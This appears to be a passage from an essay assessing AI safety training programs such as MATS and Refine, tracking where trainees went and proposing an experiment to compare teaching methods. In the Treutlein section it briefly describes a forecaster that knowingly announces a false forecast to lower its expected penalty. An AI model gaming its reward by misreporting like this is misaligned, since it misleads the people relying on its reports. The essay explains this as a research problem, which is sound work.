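The research group behind the boot camp results later found that having a good supervisor didn't predict how much students improved, so those results may not favor apprenticeship as much as they seem to. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, recruited 336 biology doctoral students, analyzed four years of data on 297 of them, and scored their papers on 12 skills. About half of the students made no steady progress or got slightly worse.

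The strongest predictor of improvement was whether postdocs took part in laboratory discussions. Students in laboratories where they did had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily, enough to raise a 20% chance to 51%. Postdocs who didn't join in made no difference. Active senior students also helped between the third and fourth years. Neither what the head of the laboratory did there nor the quality of students' relationships with faculty predicted improvement.

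The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.1 for the odds ratio. The researchers tested 78 possible predictors, and by the fourth year they were missing more than half of the scores. Laboratories where postdocs join discussions may also be better in other ways. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that an apprentice learns mainly from the famous person in charge.

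This result may also apply to theorists, even though they have no laboratory equipment to learn to use, because the survey question was about discussions "to understand contemporary concepts in your field", which theorists have all the time. In interviews, students said that postdocs showed them how to do things, gave feedback and helped them imagine an academic career.

A mentor who gives each MATS scholar an hour or two a week resembles the head of a laboratory. The closest equivalent to a postdoc would be someone who finished the program a year or two earlier and still works in the same office. Kosoy's group has nobody like this, and Refine didn't either. Wentworth's facilitators came closer, but they were usually beginners themselves. Inviting a few former trainees back to argue with the new ones would take few resources, whichever method a program uses.

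### An experiment with 80 trainees

The two views predict different results, so a program could test them. Four mentors, each with their own agenda, would each choose 20 trainees willing to accept either kind of training. For three months, half of each mentor's group, chosen by lottery, would do exercises like Wentworth's and choose their own problems, while the other half worked on the mentor's open questions. Both halves would get the same stipend, office and hours with the mentor. Because every mentor would teach both ways, a difference between the halves couldn't be due to one method having better teachers, though a mentor might still teach one method with more enthusiasm.

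Everyone would take the same kind of one-day test on arrival, at the end of training and a year later. Trainees would get an informal question from outside all four agendas and turn it into a definition and a claim that they could defend. The organizers could use questions that a neighboring field has already settled, such as an obscure one from economics or computer science, so that the graders know which definitions turned out to be useful. Two graders would score each answer without knowing who wrote it.

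The test's organizers would have to score the result rather than the method. If they gave points for including an example, the trainees who had practiced asking for examples would win automatically. It would be better to count how many of a dozen prepared cases the definition handles correctly, and to check whether the claim follows from it. The organizers would also have to supervise the test, since trainees could now have an AI model write a good answer.

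If trainees' first and last scores correlate at 0.7, 32 people in each half are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Starting with 40 in each half allows for a fifth to drop out. Grading 240 answers twice, at an hour per grading and $100 an hour, would cost $48,000. Paying each trainee $400 to come back after a year, which is what Feldon's students got annually, would add $32,000. The programs already pay for the training.

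If the trainees who did the exercises were ahead after a year, that would be good evidence that people can learn method separately and keep it. If they were ahead at the end of the program but not a year later, Wentworth's doubt would be justified. If the apprentices did better, even on a question unrelated to their agenda, that would suggest they had learned judgment from their mentors that the exercises didn't teach.

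A tie would be harder to interpret, because both methods might have worked equally well or neither might have worked. Adding 40 people who get a stipend and an office but no teaching would distinguish these cases, though their stipends would cost far more than the grading.

Few theory programs could find 80 suitable people at once, so several would have to cooperate, or the experiment would have to be spread over a few years. One program could run it with 26 people, but would then reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is a larger effect than most teaching achieves.

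## Where the trainees went, and why some stayed

Nobody has run an experiment like that one, so the best evidence of lasting effects is what past trainees did next. Researchers rarely announce that they have given up a subject, so someone who has stopped can look the same as someone who is working quietly. The safest approach is to date each person's status by their latest public work and treat their status after that as unknown.

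### Refine's five participants

Shimi grouped the participants by what they were doing in November 2022 but didn't name them, so nobody can trace what each group did later. In the same Conjecture post, he predicted that most, if not all, of the five would make relevant contributions to the field. Two of them have since published enough that their work can be followed.

Tamsin Leake came closest to what Refine was trying to produce. In 2023 she founded a nonprofit in Europe to work on agent foundations. In *Orthogonal*, she announced that she and several other researchers would pursue "formal alignment". She explained in comments elsewhere that this means writing a goal entirely in mathematics and then building an AI that wants to maximize it. The AI would take a single action, probably designing a second and more robust AI, so nobody would need to correct it along the way. The risk is that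 nobody could correct a mistake in the goal.

Leake's main agenda was QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. It tries to define a good goal in terms of what a real person who once answered a question would have written if the question had been different. Leake and Julia Persson later wrote this plan out in full mathematical form. Persson's work on it is enough for Leake to pass the direction test, at least in 2023.

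One outsider had dismissed Orthogonal, guessing it was too similar to MIRI, but donated $15,000 after reading its main posts, while still giving it a low chance of making a difference. Another regretted that so few people commented on the work, and thought the effort needed to engage with it put them off. Still, one of Refine's five trainees had her own agenda within about a year, so Shimi's verdict of 0 out of 5 may have come too early. Whether her agenda was "radically different" depends on how much it resembled MIRI's.

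Leake also hoped to run a fellowship, if she could raise the money, for people who already knew Orthogonal's agenda and wanted to work on it, even though she had graduated from the most pluralist program herself. Perhaps people who find a direction soon discover they need help with it. LessWrong's author page for Leake shows no research newer than her work at Orthogonal, and it is unclear whether Orthogonal is still operating.

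Linda Linsefors was still publishing theory more than two and a half years after Refine. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) study how one neural network could do the work of many small ones by sharing its neurons among them. An earlier post on the framework had miscalculated how the errors introduced by sharing build up from layer to layer. LessWrong also lists a March 2024 post by her on the drawbacks of this kind of sharing.

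Her work is about interpretability, but it consists of definitions and calculations, so she passes the theory test. The work doesn't show that she passes the direction test, because she and Lucius Bushnaq were correcting and extending an existing framework.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen and Paul Bricman count as unknown because their posts from Refine, listed on the AI Alignment Forum, don't cover their later careers. The posts include Shen's proposal to treat AI safety as a technical engineering problem and Gietelink Oldenziel's list of posts he would never write. Any of the three could still be doing theory.

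### Kosoy's scholars

Gergely Szucs stayed with Kosoy's agenda and has posted about it as Yegreg, from his MATS research sprint to the 2025 online course. He explained to a reader what infra-Bayesianism contributes to his work on quantum mechanics. An agent that cares about the physical world has to compare very different descriptions of it, and Szucs does this by asking which computations the universe is running under each description. The agent can't know all of these, since some concern its own source code, so it needs a theory for planning under that kind of ignorance.

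Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names Szucs alongside Kosoy and Appel on the learning-theoretic agenda, which it estimates has three full-time workers. Kosoy's undated funding request lists only herself and Appel, so Szucs's current position is uncertain. He passes the theory test as of 2025. He has extended his mentor's framework rather than starting a direction that others took up, as one would expect of a successful apprentice.

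David Matolcsi left Kosoy's agenda but kept working on theory. Arb Research lists him as a critic of both Kosoy's agenda and the Alignment Research Center's. The center wants to predict how a neural network will behave by reasoning about its internals, at least as accurately as testers could by running it on a sample of inputs. This would matter most for rare failures. If a model does something terrible on one input in ten million, a test on a million random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. Matolcsi's post on the obstacles to this research resembles his work in Kosoy's stream, where he also studied a theory closely and published its weaknesses.

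Ali Cataltepe, who wrote the automata paper with Kosoy, is unknown after that project, as are the scholars whose names she didn't publish.

### Wentworth's scholars and the PIBBSS fellows

Thomas Larsen, the best-documented of Wentworth's scholars, left theory but still works on AI safety. He co-wrote the survey of what everyone in alignment was doing. According to MATS, he worked under Wentworth in the summer of 2022 and under Nate Soares in a later cohort, then continued his research at MIRI. He left to found the Center for AI Policy, which lobbies for AI safety measures. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, and a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund paid for Refine's first cohort and for other theorists, so he now has some influence over who can afford to stay in theory.

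Wentworth's long-term collaborator is David Lorell. Arb Research lists both of them under natural abstractions and under theoretical work on shutting down AI systems. In 2025 they were publishing on natural latents, their term for summaries of a system that different minds should be able to translate into each other's terms. Lorell has clearly stayed in theoretical work, but he counts as a result of Wentworth's training only if he was one of the scholars, and their joint papers don't show whether he was.

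The later work of the 20 PIBBSS fellows of 2022 is also unknown. Even with a full list, dividing credit among training programs would be difficult. For example, Adam Shai worked with PIBBSS and co-founded Simplex, a research organization that MATS counts among the startups its own alumni founded.

| Group | Size | Passed the safety test | Passed the theory test in 2025 | Passed the direction test | Unknown |
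|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 5 | 2 | 1 (Linsefors) | 1 in 2023 (Leake) | 3 throughout, and Leake after 2023 |
| Kosoy's MATS scholars | Not published; 3 named here | 2 | 2 (Szucs, Matolcsi) | None confirmed | Cataltepe and all unnamed scholars |
| Wentworth's MATS scholars | Not published; about 15 people in one exercise | 1 (Larsen) | None confirmed | None confirmed | Everyone except Larsen |
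| PIBBSS fellows, 2022 | 20 | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed | 20 |

These counts don't show which method works better. Refine's rate on the theory test could be anything from 20%, if only Linsefors is still doing theory, to 100%. Two of Kosoy's three named scholars passed, but people who keep publishing are easier to find. Suppose three of a stream's ten scholars stayed in theory, and those three still post, as does one of the seven who left. Counting only the four who post would suggest that 75% stayed, when the true figure is 30%.

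### What the MATS figures include

MATS has much better data, but on a broader question. It reports that 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups, though the two groups may overlap.

Surveys of where alumni went reach only some of them. Richards reported on a 2024 survey of the first four MATS programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 and included Wentworth's first scholars and Kosoy's. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 in total. Of the respondents, 49% worked or interned on alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently.

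A later MATS follow-up found a lower figure for the spring 2024 extension, a four-month continuation for selected scholars. Of the 36 scholars, 18 responded, and 11 of those (61%) were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. Another four did some safety-related work, and three were unemployed.

| Group | Answered | In AI safety | If nobody else was | If everybody else was |
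|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS programs, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Spring 2024 extension | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time | 31% | 81% |

The real figures are unlikely to be at either extreme. But people with a good job in the field are probably more willing to answer a survey from the program that helped them get it, so the figures are more likely to be lower than higher.

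The newest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents but is of limited help. MATS published an unsigned analysis of the 106 whose cohorts it could match. The results in its table, which are broken down by cohort, work out to about 95% at an AI safety organization and 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so at least three-quarters of the respondents would have to be in both categories. MATS may be counting the labs' safety teams as safety organizations, but its written summary gives the share working at safety nonprofits or companies as 50 to 80% or more, which doesn't match the table. In the summary, MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and calls the survey evidence about the upper limit of the program's effect.

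None of these categories separates theorists from people who run experiments. MATS lists theory on its home page as one of seven tracks, alongside experimental work, policy, security, biological risk, forecasting and founding new organizations. An employer's name isn't enough to identify a theorist either. Naci Cankaya, a MATS alumnus, works at MIRI, but he studies how countries could verify agreements to limit AI development, not agent foundations.

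Comparing the number of trainees with the number of jobs in theory gives a rough check. Arb Research estimates the full-time staff on each research direction it covers, and its eight estimates for theory about single AI systems add up to between 14 and 73 people. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, some people appear under more than one, and the total leaves out theory about groups of AI systems. Still, MATS had trained 446 people when it advertised its summer 2026 program. If 80% of them are in the field, that is about 357 people, nearly five times the top estimate, so most of them must be doing other work.

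So a high overall retention rate could hide a low one for theorists. Suppose 10 of every 100 alumni came to do theory, and only 2 of them are still in AI safety. If 78 of the other 90 have also stayed, the program's overall rate is 80%.

### Commitment before the program

Some people may have stayed because they were going to anyway, and Linsefors fits this explanation best. She mentioned in a comment that she started studying AI safety in 2017. By 2019 she was running workshops on it, and she later helped organize AI Safety Camp. Refine took up at most a few months of her long career, and she would probably have been doing research in 2025 without it.

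Jesse Hoogland fits less well. He credits MATS with setting him up as a technical safety researcher. As a scholar in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI, he became interested in how models develop during training. He then helped organize two conferences that led to a new research agenda called developmental interpretability, which draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. He is now the executive director of Timaeus, which works on this agenda. He passes the direction test, and his direction wasn't his mentor's, although much of the work is experimental. His account comes from a testimonial on a recruiting page, so he may be giving the program too much credit.

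Because programs select their trainees, it is very hard to tell whether people stayed in the field because of the training or because they were already committed. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 program, or about 5%. People selected this way would probably do well after almost any program. AI Safety Camp takes many more beginners, and Linsefors passed on an estimate that 5 to 10% of its participants become new researchers. The camp spends at most about $3,000 on each participant, while she guessed that MATS spends around $50,000. The gap between the camp's 5 to 10% and MATS's 80% reflects who gets in, how much each program spends and how each one counts success, and nobody can say how much of it is due to teaching.

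Prior commitment might also matter more for theory than for experiments. A newcomer who likes machine learning can find an interesting job in many places, but somebody who wants to define what an agent is has little reason to continue unless they believe the question matters. Shimi similarly concluded that Refine should have selected harder for people who wanted to work on conceptual alignment immediately.

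### A salary and somewhere to work

So many trainees probably leave theory because most people can't do unpaid research for long. Kosoy mentioned in the advertisement for her second cohort that one earlier scholar had a long-term position on her agenda. That scholar, who may well be Szucs, fits this explanation, since Kosoy found money for the position and the scholar stayed.

A third of the 18 extension scholars who answered were doing independent research, and most scholars who considered that path worried about its stability. Many had hoped to join frontier labs, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. The three unemployed scholars had been without paid work for five months. Most of these scholars were not theorists, but theorists have fewer employers to apply to. Theorists are at least cheap to fund. MATS gives each fellow $1,250 a week to live on and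 $2,000 a week for computing, and a theorist needs very little of the computing money.

Larsen is the clearest counterexample. He left a place at MIRI, where theorists had worked for years, to start an advocacy group. He presumably had enough theoretical work there, so he must have changed his mind about what was most useful.

A job seems to have had the opposite effect on Johannes Treutlein. As a MATS scholar under Hubinger, he co-wrote a long conceptual paper on using predictive models safely. He followed it with a theoretical paper on how to reward honest forecasts when the forecast changes what happens. For example, suppose a forecaster receives the usual penalty, the square of its error. If it announces a 40% chance of a bank run, nervous depositors make the true chance 40%, and its expected penalty is 0.24. If it announces 0%, depositors calm down and the true chance falls to 10%, so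 its expected penalty is only 0.10, even though it knows the forecast is false.

Treutlein began a doctorate at CHAI, an AI safety research center at Berkeley, and since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on testing its alignment methods. The move was probably good for safety and for him, but he passes the theory test only if he also does theory there. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on improving the behavior of current models, mostly at AI companies, so a theorist who wants a steady job has many more openings outside theory.

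### Colleagues and open problems

A collaborator can keep a project going when results are slow. Wentworth and Lorell fit this pattern, since they were still publishing together in 2025 on an agenda Wentworth had begun several years earlier. Bushnaq, Linsefors's co-author, also came through AI Safety Camp, and says he might never have become an AI safety researcher without it. He started a project there that was still going at Apollo Research two years later. Whether or not Bushnaq and Linsefors met through the camp, programs do introduce people who go on working together.

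Matolcsi doesn't fit this pattern. He wrote his reviews of Kosoy's theory and the Alignment Research Center's alone, and he kept doing theory after leaving the group that trained him. He may have had plenty of informal discussion, which a list of authors wouldn't show.

Colleagues can also lead people out of theory. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Hubinger's scholars, credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, which he now directs. He argued that founders need to know and trust one another, and that MATS let people with similar interests see each other's work without committing to anything. Apollo mostly tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, so those colleagues helped keep him in AI safety, though not as a theorist.

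A mentor's list of open problems could matter too, because a trainee who finishes one project can go straight on to the next. Szucs moved from logic to quantum mechanics within Kosoy's framework and had another question to work on at every stage. Treutlein also had open questions, such as how to reward a forecaster whose forecasts change the world, but he moved to a company anyway. Leake shows that a trainee can do without a mentor's list, at least for a while, by inventing her own agenda. If she has stopped, it probably isn't because she ran out of questions, since a new agenda has more than one person can answer.

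So a supply of problems seems to affect which theory people do more than whether they do any. Having that supply is still an advantage of apprenticeship, since Refine's participants had to find each new question themselves. But it depends on the mentor's group having money, and Kosoy had to cancel her 2025 program for lack of it.

### Larsen's comparison with studying alone

Larsen is one of the few people to have compared a program with learning a single framework. He says MATS made him learn alignment more than three times as fast as he would have through his alternative, "independently learning infra-bayesianism because I liked math". Before MATS, he had no view of his own about which parts of the alignment problem were important. The program gave him a much deeper view, and afterward he felt able to focus on the parts that mattered most and on what confused him.

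This partly supports Wentworth's approach. Larsen would have picked a framework because he enjoyed its mathematics, before he could judge whether it addressed the right problem. A program that started with general exercises and a broad survey seems to have taught him to consider the problem first. The survey also required him to understand many agendas, which someone working through the proofs of one would have had little reason to do.

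But Larsen was comparing MATS with studying alone, which nobody in this debate recommends. Kosoy's trainees had a weekly call, detailed comments and somebody to tell them which topics to skip. Demski worked through the same material without a mentor and still wasn't fluent after a lot of effort. So part of Larsen's factor of three probably comes from having any mentor and colleagues, and an apprentice would have had those too. He also chose the number himself, for a program that uses his testimonial to recruit.

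His figure also implies a much smaller saving than Wentworth's guess that the training saved at least three years. The summer program lasted about 14 weeks. At three times the normal speed, a trainee would learn as much in that time as in 42 weeks alone, which saves about six months. Saving three years would require learning about 12 times as fast. "More than three" could mean 12, but he would probably have said so if he thought it was that high.

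In the 2025 survey, the most common answer about how MATS had helped was greater research or technical skill, which 32 alumni gave. Another 30 answers cited a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from a mentor. The written summary concludes that skill matters less than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the other answers are added together. A stronger résumé is of limited value to theorists because few employers are hiring them.

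Training might still explain why some people stay. Matolcsi's case fits this explanation reasonably well. He was unsure whether to apply to Kosoy, spent a few months learning to critically analyze a theory, and was still doing this with other theories in 2025. Larsen's case doesn't fit, because by his account the training worked very well, but he left theory anyway. Good general training teaches people to ask what matters most, and some will conclude that policy matters most.

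If Larsen had studied only infra-Bayesianism and stuck with it, he might have joined Kosoy's first cohort that November and still be proving regret bounds today. He would then pass the theory test, but by his own estimate he would have understood the alignment problem much less well when he chose what to work on.
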